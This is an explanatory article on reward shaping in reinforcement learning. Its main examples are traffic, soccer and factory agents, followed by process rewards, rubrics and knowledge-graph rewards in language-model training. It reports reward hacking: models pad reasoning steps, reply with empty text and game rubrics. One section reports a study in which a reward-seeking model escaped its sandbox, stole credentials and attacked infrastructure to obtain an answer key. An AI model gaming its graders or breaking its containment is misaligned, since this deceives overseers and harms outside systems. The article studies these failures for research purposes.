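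Whether an added reward does harm depends on how much of the task the agent must give up to collect more of it, and how much the agent gains by doing so. In the bus example, the controller gives up one bus for every two cars, so the swap raises its total reward only if the added reward is more than 0.5 per car. At 0.4 per car, releasing three buses earns 3 and the alternative in the last row earns 2.6, so the controller does better by releasing the buses. If the lights had 100 seconds of green, the controller could release all seven vehicles, and even a reward of 1 per car would do no harm.

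Successful soccer projects make the added rewards too small for agents to gain by collecting them instead of scoring. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) evolved a simulated team, and they also gave credit for getting near the ball and kicking it. But they scaled each kind of credit so that it outweighed all the lesser kinds combined. Getting near the ball counted for at most a thousandth of a point per player, kicking for a hundredth, and scoring for whole points, so vibrating next to the ball could never make up for a goal. Their team finished in the middle of the rankings at the 1998 RoboCup, the robot soccer championship.

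*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a reward weight of 1,000 for a goal and 0.05 for speed towards the ball. Ignoring discounting, a robot running towards the ball at a speed of 1 would need 20,000 steps to earn as much as it does from one goal.

Recent projects still have to guard against the same exploits. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) rewards the robot for the speed of the ball towards the goal, and caps this reward at 6 so that the agent won't exploit it with excessively hard kicks. Such a cap limits the reward for one step but not how often the agent can collect it. The robot also earns 1 at every step for keeping the ball in view, which it can do without kicking.

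*Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026) addresses that second problem. Its robot receives a reward at each step for staying upright, and because kicking risks a fall, the robot could do better by standing still. The researchers therefore cut this reward to a tenth until the robot has touched the ball, and added a potential-based reward to teach balance instead. They say they can give the potential-based reward a high weight, whereas every other weight is a compromise between stability and kick quality.

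Another approach is to use penalties alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes a competition to control a simulated person with a prosthetic leg. One team found that agents chased "fake rewards" whenever it added positive ones, so it switched to penalties for stiff knees, crossed legs and feet pointing the wrong way. An agent can't gain reward by repeating a penalized action, but too many penalties can outweigh the reward for doing the task. The team capped the total penalty at 9 per step, while moving at the right speed earned 10, so walking badly at that speed still earned some reward. Standing still, which the original reward had barely discouraged, now lost reward.

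Rewards that use named concepts, such as those an ontology would supply, need the same care. The agents in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) work with objects such as the player and the platforms of an Atari game. To get an agent to climb to a young kangaroo instead of pursuing other rewards, the researchers added a reward for progress along the route. The agent loses reward when it moves in the wrong direction, a penalty that the bicycle example lacked. But the added reward is 0 on the step after a crash, so an agent that crashes and has to start again keeps the reward for the progress it lost.

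## Does the same problem arise in training language models?

Developers also add rewards when they use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason, and their models have learned to collect those rewards at the expense of the task. Here the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and an action adds the next piece of text. The base reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one.

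A long response can contain dozens of steps, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which steps went wrong. Developers therefore add other terms to the reward. A *process reward* scores each intermediate step, usually with a second neural network called a process reward model. Format rewards encourage the model to put its answer where a program can find it, and length terms discourage rambling. Where no program can check the answer, as with medical advice, developers often score the response against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, and that score may be the entire reward.

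### How padding beats good reasoning

Suppose a process reward model gives every step a score of 0.9, and the developer adds up the scores. A response with five good steps earns 4.5, plus another 5 for a correct answer, for a total of 9.5. A response padded to twenty steps earns 18, so it gets the higher reward even when its answer is wrong.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found this problem in a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. They gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and each process score, which rates one reasoning step, a weight of 1. Before training, the model solved 24.90% of the problems in MATH, a standard benchmark. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 30.58%, but training with summed process rewards lowered it to 11.16% after one pass through the data. The model had learned to write many short, empty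 steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. Even "Step nothing" scored 0.13, so adding a step always increased the total reward.

The way Gao and colleagues trained the process reward model probably contributed. They labelled a step correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. An empty remark after sound reasoning easily passes that test because it leaves the reasoning intact.

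They tried two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.9, all the steps in the example earn 0, and a step that scores 0.4 earns −0.5. *Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score and drops the score of the last step, so that almost all the scores cancel when the rewards are added up. Using both remedies raised accuracy to 31.44%. They stopped the damage, but the process reward then contributed little. The combination beat rewarding correct answers alone on five of six models, by less than one percentage point each time.

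### Do difference rewards preserve the best policy?

A more common scheme rewards each step for the rise in score since the previous step. These rewards add up to the last score minus the first. If the question alone scores 0.5 and both responses end at 0.9, the response with five good steps and the one with twenty padded steps both get a total reward of 0.4.

The developer has in effect added a bonus for the final score, which differs between responses. The added reward resembles potential-based shaping with γ = 1 and the score as the potential, but the guarantee doesn't apply because it requires a potential of 0 at the end of the episode, and the finished response keeps its score.

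If scores lie between 0 and 1 and a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer to a given question can at best tie with a correct one. However, a model often can't tell which of its answers are right, and training reinforces habits that carry over from one question to the next. In this invented example, one habit produces plain but reliable working, and the other produces polished working with more mistakes:

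| Habit | Correct answers | Average final score | Return with differences | Return with a final potential of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 0.5 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Polished | 60% | 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |

If only the differences in potential are added to the reward, training favours the polished habit. Setting the final potential to 0 makes the last step subtract all the added reward the model has gained, so the plain habit scores 0.2 higher, as it does under the base reward.

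Delta doesn't preserve the optimal policy either. It subtracts in the opposite direction, so the rewards add up to the score of the first step, which the model also writes. Suppose one opening scores 0.98 and another 0.60. Under the weights that Gao and colleagues used, the difference of 0.38 adds as much reward as 7.6 percentage points of accuracy. The model would earn more reward with the first opening even if it led to the right answer 5 percentage points less often.

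The same problem arises in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), which builds a reward from differences in a "thinking" score and states a theorem that the optimal policy stays the same. But by the paper's own derivation, the differences add up to the thinking score of the finished response. At least among correct responses, one with a high thinking score now earns a higher reward than one with a low score, a preference that the base reward doesn't contain.

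*TACO* (2026) is more cautious. It trains models to use tools and rewards a model based on how using a tool changes whether it can answer correctly. The paper uses the theorem to argue that the form of this reward is sound, but doesn't treat it as a guarantee for the whole method. One reason for caution is that a model can also increase this reward by doing worse before it uses the tool. If the developer rewards only this change, a model that is wrong before the tool call and right afterwards earns more than one that was right all along.

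Some developers want to change the best policy. The base reward usually ignores how long a response is, so *SHAPE* (2026) multiplies the new potential by a factor that shrinks as a step gets longer. With a factor of 0.95, a step that reaches a potential of 0.8 loses 0.04, while one that reaches 0.1 loses only 0.005. This lets the model explore in long steps early on, when the potential is low. The paper proves that every correct response still earns more than every incorrect one. That property also holds in the table above, yet the less accurate habit earns more there.

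By contrast, *Length Value Model* (2026) uses length in a potential, so the added rewards can cancel over a whole response. Steps that seem to bring the response closer to its end earn more, but a short response earns no bonus overall. The paper recommends keeping the potential fixed during training. Devlin and Kudenko's result would also allow a changing potential if the program stored each state's value on arrival and did not recompute it later.

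### Counting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blamed the summing itself. Their method, PURE, values a response by its lowest-scoring step. Five good steps and twenty padded ones are then both worth 0.9, and a single step at 0.2 brings either response down to 0.2. To fit this into ordinary training programs, they multiply each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores:

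weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σ exp(−rⱼ / T)

Here rᵢ is the score of step i, and the sum runs over all steps. With their setting of T = 0.1, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give a total of 0.201.

With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. The process reward model scored "thinking" steps higher than attempts at a solution, so the language model learned to think without solving anything. By step 80, its average accuracy on five maths benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the worst-step rule, the language model did about as well as one trained on correct answers, and reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps.

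At step 270, however, the process score kept rising while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply "Thank you" or write nothing. A process reward model of this kind reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening doesn't depend on whether anything follows. The worst-step rule may also encourage such replies, since each further step can lower the total but never raise it.

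Cheng and colleagues then added a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems. Training stayed stable, and average accuracy reached 53.3%, about five points more than with the correct-answer reward alone. Most of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. They report the best checkpoint of each run, so the averages leave out any later decline.

Doubling the process rewards on another model made training collapse even with these answer checks. The model had started to produce long, repetitive responses that the checker still marked correct, and five updates were enough to ruin the model.

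Models can also change how they divide responses into steps. In one variant of PURE, a flaw in the baseline penalised responses with more steps, and the model learned to put everything into a single step. *ExpRL* (2026) reports a similar result, using "###" as the divider between steps. After training with process rewards and a length penalty, many responses contained one divider or none. The researchers attribute this mainly to the interaction with the length penalty, since a run without the penalty kept a much broader range of step counts.

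### Avoiding or limiting learned rewards

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed the reasoning model R1, tried process reward models early on and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises DeepSeek's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and developers have to keep retraining it. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that many designs for process rewards failed on all three model sizes and both datasets. Plausible ways to score steps, where they existed, differed greatly between tasks such as linear algebra and logical inference.

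DeepSeek instead began with fixed rules that check the answer and its format. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety only in the final stage, once the model could reason well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model still hacked the helpfulness reward, and that such hacking can reduce performance on complex reasoning.

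*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to limit such rewards. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a network trained on people's preferences scores each response.) "Shaping" here means transforming the score, not adding a term to it:

new reward = σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The score r_ref belongs to a reference response to the same prompt. The new reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that the response is better than the reference, averaged over several references. If the two responses score the same, the reward is 0.50, and if the new response leads by 2 points, the reward is 0.88. Increasing the lead from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02, so the model gains little by pushing its score to extremes.

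Because σ is an increasing function, the highest-scoring response to each prompt stays the highest, but the ranking of policies can change. For example, a policy that always leads by 2 gets an average reward of 0.88 after σ is applied. A policy that leads by 0 or 6 with equal probability has a higher average lead, 3, but its average reward is only 0.75.

### Rewards from a knowledge graph

The closest current counterpart to Ghanadbashi's ontology-derived terms is a reward computed from a knowledge graph. The graph stores facts as triples, such as a drug, the relation "may treat" and a disease. Developers can follow a path through several triples, write a question about it, and reward the model for reasoning along that path, so nobody has to grade each step by hand.

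Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, did this with a graph based on the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical concepts. They first trained Qwen3 models on worked solutions to 19,660 multiple-choice questions, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 more. A right answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 1. To this they add

path reward = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3, 1.5)

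*Coverage* is the share of the words for the path's concepts that appear in the model's reasoning. The 0.3 applies only if at least two match, which discourages trivial matches, and a separate factor reduces the reward for repetitive text. Without repetition, the extremes are:

| | Names no concept on the path | Names every concept on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Wrong answer | −1.0 | 0.5 |

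A right answer adds 1.1 to the reward and full coverage adds 1.5, so a wrong answer that names everything gets a higher reward than a right answer that names nothing. A habit that raises coverage by 25 percentage points adds 0.3, which offsets a 27-point drop in accuracy.

The path reward matches words without checking how the reasoning connects them. A response that claims a drug causes the disease it treats receives the same coverage as one that states the relation correctly. One sample response in the paper picks the right option but describes a 17-year-old patient as "not yet of childbearing age", an error that coverage can't detect.

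Kansal and Jha tested their 14-billion-parameter model on 3,675 new questions. It answered 83.62% correctly, compared with 75.95% for a model trained only on worked solutions. The gain was largest, at 11.1 points, on questions that needed five links in the graph, although the training questions needed at most three. On the hardest questions, the model also outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two much larger general models.

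That comparison doesn't isolate the path reward, because the baseline had no reinforcement learning at all. Kansal and Jha separated the two on an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Reward in the reinforcement learning stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No such stage | 70.86% |
| Answer only (1 if right, 0 if wrong) | 79.46% |
| Answer only (0.1 if right, −1 if wrong) | 79.54% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Path and answer (1 or 0) | 68.03% |
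| Path and answer (0.1 or −1) | 82.20% |

Rewarding answers alone produced 8.7 of the 11.3 points gained, and the path reward added the other 2.7, but that contribution is uncertain. The training method subtracts the average reward of the attempts at each question, so only the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers matters. That gap is 1 in one scheme and 1.1 in the other. The two schemes gave nearly identical results without the path reward, as expected, but differed by 14 points with it. Unless the runs also differed in some other way, chance variation between runs may be larger than the benefit of the path reward. In models not first trained on worked solutions, adding the path reward lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 points at all three amounts of training data.

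The only robustness test shuffled the incorrect answer options, which lowered the model's score by 1.2 points. This shows that the model doesn't depend much on the order of the options, but it doesn't show whether the model names concepts without using them. To test that directly, researchers could compare coverage with accuracy during training or have doctors check the reasoning.

Kansal and Jha did see hacking with another reward, which was for "thinking quality". It gave half its points for reasoning longer than 20 characters, and the rest for words such as "therefore" and for numbered lists. When they combined all their rewards, accuracy fell to 55.21%. They also cite Khatwani and colleagues (2025), who used language models to judge reasoning over a medical graph and found that the benefits transferred poorly to diagnosis.

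### Rubrics that reward saying more

A rubric resembles an ontology with importance weights. Each criterion has a weight, a language model judges which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the met criteria's share of the total weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two problems with this method. The judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may omit something important.

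To measure the first, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions and had three stronger models check the judge's decisions. They calculated what share of the criteria the judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint were rejected by all three checkers. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges made similar errors. They often credited a response that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or that only implied a claim.

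A stronger judge didn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

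The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight was on criteria that reward a response for containing something. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points to safety items, such as advising the user to see a doctor, which a model can satisfy with a standard disclaimer. Listing everything a response should leave out is much harder. The evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, but it fits the pattern of the path reward, which also gives credit for mentioning things.

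*Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't tune its responses to a fixed list. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best and raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. But random removal can't supply a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the rubric before training starts.

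### When hacking spreads beyond the task

In the cases so far, the model did badly at the task it was trained on. In 2025, Anthropic published a study of wider misbehaviour in models that had learned to hack rewards in its production training environments. For a follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable.

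The model learned to cheat in training and went much further in simulated tests, where it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. It also gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The version before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack. When there was no clear grader, the trained model appeared to behave well, which makes the problem hard to detect with ordinary tests. OpenAI calls this pattern "reward-seeking", meaning that the model acts on what it believes its grader rewards.

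Qi and colleagues did not compare training with and without an added shaping reward, and a policy-preserving term would have left the flaws in their environments unchanged. Their results still suggest that an exploitable reward can cause harm well outside the task, and it would be risky to assume that added rewards are an exception.

Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and that it has renewed efforts to fix or remove faulty environments. However, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

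How far the misbehaviour spreads also depends on how the training prompts present reward hacking. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose when models began to hack their rewards, but not in runs where they never learned to. When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable in that setting, the models that hacked scored about as well on alignment as those that never did. Teaching a model the same idea beforehand, through synthetic documents, changed what it said about hacking but did not give the same protection.

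## What happens when the ontology is wrong?

A reward computed from an ontology carries over the ontology's mistakes. Four kinds of fault can occur, shown here with invented examples from the traffic controller:

| Fault | Example | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight or label | An engineer gives ambulances a weight of 2 instead of 20 | Three cars outweigh an ambulance |
| Missing concept | The ontology has no entry for trams | Delaying a full tram costs nothing |
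| Stale fact | The ontology still lists a bus lane that the city has opened to all traffic | Cars in that lane earn the reward for buses |
| Sensor reading mapped to the wrong concept | The camera software takes a breakdown truck with flashing lights for an ambulance | The truck gets an ambulance's priority |

An expert could find a wrong weight, a missing tram or an outdated bus lane by reading the file. The mistake about the truck wouldn't show up there, because it is in the software that links the camera to the ontology.

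### A label that can put urgent orders last

The factory ontology in *Advancing Sustainable Manufacturing* labels order priority as negative because many urgent orders complicate processing. The resulting objective of minimising priority has two possible meanings.

Suppose a queue holds two urgent orders with a priority of 3 each and three routine orders with a priority of 1 each. Processing an urgent order lowers the total priority in the queue from 9 to 6, while processing a routine one lowers it only to 8. An agent that minimises this total therefore takes the urgent orders first. An agent that minimises the priority of the order it picks takes the routine ones first, and if routine orders keep arriving, it never processes the urgent ones.

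The published results don't show whether high-priority orders suffered. These made up 20% of the simulated orders, but the researchers measured waiting times and failures for all orders together.

Their system checks whether the agent's choice can affect the property behind each derived reward. For example, it rejects the number of machines in a group as a reward for choosing a machine. But a label with the wrong sign passes this check. The researchers write that the impact of an incorrect belief "must be assessed to prevent scheduling errors", and they leave this to future work.

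### Common sense in an adventure game

Two earlier studies turned symbolic knowledge into potentials, and one of them tested false knowledge. The other, *Using Common Sense for Decision Making in an Adventure Game* (Ramachandran, 2007), took its knowledge from ConceptNet, a large network of everyday facts. In one game, the agent has to escape from a dungeon through a locked door. One room holds the key, and another holds a useless banana. In a second game, the agent has to find a flashlight and batteries and combine them to light up a room.

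The program first looks for the feature that the winning action switches on. In the dungeon this is "door open", which gets a score of 1. The program then looks up the likely consequences of every other feature in ConceptNet. ConceptNet lists an open door as a consequence of having the key, with a relevance of 0.38, so "have key" scores 1 × 0.38 = 0.38. The search continues backwards from there and drops any link that scores 0.01 or less. The potential of a state is the sum of the scores of the features true in it, so picking up the key raises the potential by 0.38.

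The shaped agent's convergence time improved by roughly 60% over ordinary Q-learning. Using the scores as starting values for value iteration, a planning method that is given the rules of the game, made little difference. Ramachandran attributes this to the starting values fading after a few iterations, whereas shaping persists. However, Wiewiora proved that shaping a Q-learner with a fixed potential is equivalent to changing its starting values. A likelier reason is that value iteration updates every state in each round, so it does no exploring that the scores could guide.

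Ramachandran expected that false beliefs could mislead an agent, but that a well-built learning algorithm would always recover, though it might take longer. The experiments didn't test this.

### Flags that do not exist

Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, did test it. Their agent collects flags in a maze of rooms and halls, and on reaching the exit it earns 100 for each flag. The designer describes the rooms, their connections and the location of each flag in STRIPS, a formal language for planning problems. A planning program works out a sequence of steps from this description, and the potential rises with each step:

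Φ(s) = step reached in the plan × (maximum reward / number of steps in the plan)

An agent that leaves the plan keeps the potential of the last step it reached, and the final state has a potential of 0.

The researchers then added flags to the description that weren't in the maze. An outdated description that lists a flag someone has since removed would have the same effect. In one example, the plan sends the agent to room C for flag C and then to room A for flag A. Flag C doesn't exist, but every later step in the plan requires the agent to have it. The agent therefore never gets past entering room C in the plan, and the potential doesn't guide it to flag A, which is real.

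To repair the knowledge, the agent tracks how often it finds each flag. If the ratio of successes to failures falls below 0.3, it searches the room where the flag is supposed to be, square by square. If the flag isn't there, the program deletes it from the description and makes a new plan. The checks begin only after a few hundred episodes, so that the program doesn't delete real flags while the agent is still exploring.

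Efthymiadis and colleagues compared this agent with one that never repaired its knowledge and one that had correct knowledge from the start. They tested one, two and three false flags, with ten runs of 50,000 episodes each. After a few hundred poor episodes, the repairing agent performed as well as the one with correct knowledge. The agent without repair stayed below the optimum throughout, and its performance did not change significantly after episode 5,000. Tests with up to eight false flags gave similar results.

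The repair works only for things that are in the description but not in the maze. It can't add a flag the designer left out. It also requires a maze that doesn't change and an agent that can return to an earlier position at will, which is possible in a simulation but not at a road junction.

### Does more training correct the mistake?

In the maze, the added reward is potential-based, so the best policy under the shaped reward is still the best policy for the task. False knowledge in this form only slows learning, but learning can then take more time than the designer has. For the agent without repair, 50,000 episodes were not enough.

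If the added reward isn't potential-based, false knowledge can change which policy is best, and then more training doesn't help. Suppose ConceptNet had wrongly linked the banana to the open door with a score of 0.38. Escaping earns 1, γ is 0.9, and the designer adds 0.38 each time the agent picks up the banana. The agent can collect this reward forever by repeatedly picking up the banana and dropping it, as with the bonus for entering state B in the earlier example. The loop earns 0.38 / (1 − 0.81) = 2, twice the reward for escaping, so even an agent standing at the open door would do better to stay. If the designer used the same score as a potential, the loop would earn nothing. Ramachandran gives a similar warning about the key, so even correct knowledge can trap the agent if the designer turns it into a simple bonus.

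The factory agent has no such protection, because the learners that choose orders train only on the derived rewards. If "minimising priority" means minimising the priority of the order the agent picks, the best policy for that objective is to leave urgent orders until last, and longer training only brings the learner closer to that policy.

### Lava that nobody mentioned

If the ontology lacks a concept, there is no weight or label for an engineer to correct. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer didn't think of lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it, and the robot drives straight through it.

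Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour in training)

A higher β means the robot trusts the designer's skill more. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards are likely. Since the training environment contains no lava, a true reward that penalizes lava explains the written reward just as well as one that ignores it. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava, even though the written reward implicitly gives it a value of zero.

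Uncertainty alone isn't enough to keep the robot safe. Suppose the target is worth 20 and each step costs 1. The short route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while the detour takes eight. The robot considers three values for lava equally likely:

| Value of the lava square | Short route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 26 | 12 |
| 0 | 16 | 12 |
| −10 | 6 | 12 |
| Average | 16 | 12 |
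| Worst case | 6 | 12 |

A robot that maximises average reward still drives through the lava, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which is the detour.

Experiments tested this on simulated maps. The training maps had only dirt and grass around the target, while the test maps were 5% lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when each type of terrain had its own feature. It also did well when it had only 50 raw measurements per square and no feature for lava.

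All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it as the target. This version is the most like an ontology, which also translates observations into named concepts before a program computes the reward. If the software labels every tram as a "car", the later calculations contain no sign that anything unfamiliar is on the road.

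The method has other limits. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The calculation requires solving a planning problem many times, which is slow in complex environments. The method also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and it can't work well unless the rewards the robot considers possible at the start include one close to the true reward.

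Inverse reward design needs the written reward, the alternatives the designer could have chosen, and a model of how the agent behaves in the training environment, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains. It does not need expert demonstrations, though *Advancing Sustainable Manufacturing* sets it aside on the grounds that it does. To apply it to an ontology, engineers would have to record which traffic conditions they had in mind when they set the weights. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to designers who write a separate reward for each of several environments, and combines these rewards as evidence.

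### Sensors that report the wrong concept

Even an accurate sensor is often wrong about rare events. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a grid with 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not a machine is present. When it reports one, the probability that a machine is really there is

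(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) = 0.65

Ambulances are rarer still. If one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, only 9% of the ambulance reports from a detector with the same accuracy are correct. A controller that acted on every report would give priority to about ten ordinary vehicles for each real ambulance.

Parac and colleagues study *reward machines*, which divide a task into stages. Named events, such as "has coffee", move the agent from one stage to the next and determine its reward. The factory system also uses a reward machine, which it builds from the ontology, so a wrongly detected event could put the agent in the wrong stage.

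Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compared three ways of handling unreliable detections:

| Method | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Treat the best guess as fact | Dug up fool's gold at a square it thought 60% likely to hold gold, then went straight to the depot. In a driving task, it reversed through red lights, which its forward-facing camera couldn't see |
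| Use probabilities, but treat every detection as independent | Dug at the same square again and again. In a cleaning task, it stayed outside the kitchen and did no chores |
| Estimate the current stage from the whole history | Dug at several squares, waited for green and cleaned the kitchen |

The second method fails because it counts the same evidence repeatedly. If a square has a 30% chance of holding gold, digging there twice doesn't improve the odds, but the method raises its estimate to 51%, and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs. In the kitchen, each chore had a one-third chance of already being done. The agent's estimate that the chores were done rose with every step it spent outside, until it was almost certain nothing was left to do.

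These agents received the true reward during training, so they got no reward for being wrong about the stage of the task. Parac and colleagues instead compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the stage. Their system also learns the reward machine from unreliable detections, and learns a new one when its beliefs about how episodes ended don't match how they did end. In most tasks it did about as well as agents with a handwritten machine. A method that ignored noise did well on most tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with unreliable ones. When detections were right 80% of the time, the new system could handle tasks that required visiting three places in order, but its performance began to fall at four places and dropped drastically at five.

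They also add a potential-based reward, whose potential is an average over all possible stages, weighted by the agent's belief that it is in each one. This reward sped up learning in the coffee task.

### How an agent profits from a misread state

Random sensor errors partly cancel out over a long training run, but an error that occurs every time the agent reaches a certain state does not. If that error raises the reward, the agent is likely to find the state as it searches for high rewards.

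Suppose a radar detector stops reporting a car once it has stood still for 30 seconds. If ten cars wait at a red light for that long, they disappear from the count. The program that computes the efficiency rate registers a drop from ten waiting cars to none and gives a reward of 10/10 = 1, the same as for clearing the queue. The controller can earn this reward by keeping the light red.

A potential computed from the same count would remove this incentive, because its rewards cancel over the whole run, but it would not protect the base reward. If the program also takes waiting times from the radar, the total waiting time appears to fall when the cars disappear from the radar data, and the controller earns base reward even though the queue is still there.

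Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, measured how badly this can go on a grid of 25 squares. Each goal square is worth 0.9 per step and each empty square 0.1. One faulty square appears to give 1 but is really worth 0. They compared Q-learning with a *quantilising* agent, which explores the grid, picks at random among the squares whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. The table shows average rewards after a million steps, with a threshold of 0.2:

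| Goal squares | Agent | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 1 | Quantilising | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Q-learning | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Quantilising | 0.92 | 0.74 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the faulty square, regardless of the number of real goals. The quantilising agent did better with four goals because four of the five squares it could pick were real goals. Its results varied widely between runs because an agent that picked the faulty square stayed there. The method therefore suits tasks with many good options and few faulty ones.

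Everitt and colleagues also proved that no agent can solve the problem from observed rewards alone if there is no limit on how those rewards may be wrong. In the worst case, every agent loses at least half as much true reward as the worst possible agent. An agent therefore needs some information that the fault doesn't affect. The maze agent got it by searching the room, and the system that learns reward machines got it from reliable reports of whether each episode had succeeded. For the junction, it could come from a camera that still counts the cars the radar has lost.

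## How can a designer use the knowledge without changing the task?

Experts often give advice about actions, such as "switch the lights when an ambulance is waiting". A reward based directly on such advice is usually not potential-based, so it can change the best policy. A designer who only wants faster learning can convert the reward into a safer form, reduce its influence over time, or use the knowledge outside the reward.

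### Learning a potential from any added reward

Writing advice directly as a potential can discourage the action it was meant to encourage. In the earlier junction example, a high potential for releasing the ambulance made that action look worse. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed a method in which the expert states the reward directly and a program works out the potential.

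Call the expert's reward g. While the agent learns its task, the program learns a second Q-function, Φ, from −g instead of r. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies the Bellman equation on average:

Φ(s, a) = −g(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Moving the terms around gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = g(s, a)

The left side is a potential-based reward for actions, and on average it equals the reward the expert asked for. For Φ to converge, the agent's Q-values must change much more slowly than Φ. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if Φ starts at 0, the agent can pick the action with the highest Q-value and the optimal policy stays the same.

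They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with a reward only at the goal, in the corner opposite the start. The expert's reward was 1 for every move right or down. An agent that receives this reward directly can get more by stepping right and left forever than by reaching the goal. With their γ of 0.99, stepping back and forth is worth about 50, while the shortest route is worth about 32, including 1 for the goal. Over 100 episodes, the agent trained this way got worse, but the agent with the converted reward learned much faster than one without shaping. On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the agent with the converted reward did better than with any of the four alternatives and balanced the pole reliably after 30 episodes.

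Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found an error in the argument. The shaped Q-value differs from the original one by the current potential, not the initial one:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

Starting Φ at 0 therefore protects only the first step. Later, −Φ approximates all the future advice reward from the expert, so Q′ is the future base reward plus that advice reward. An agent that maximises Q′ is again optimising r + g, the task that the conversion was meant to avoid.

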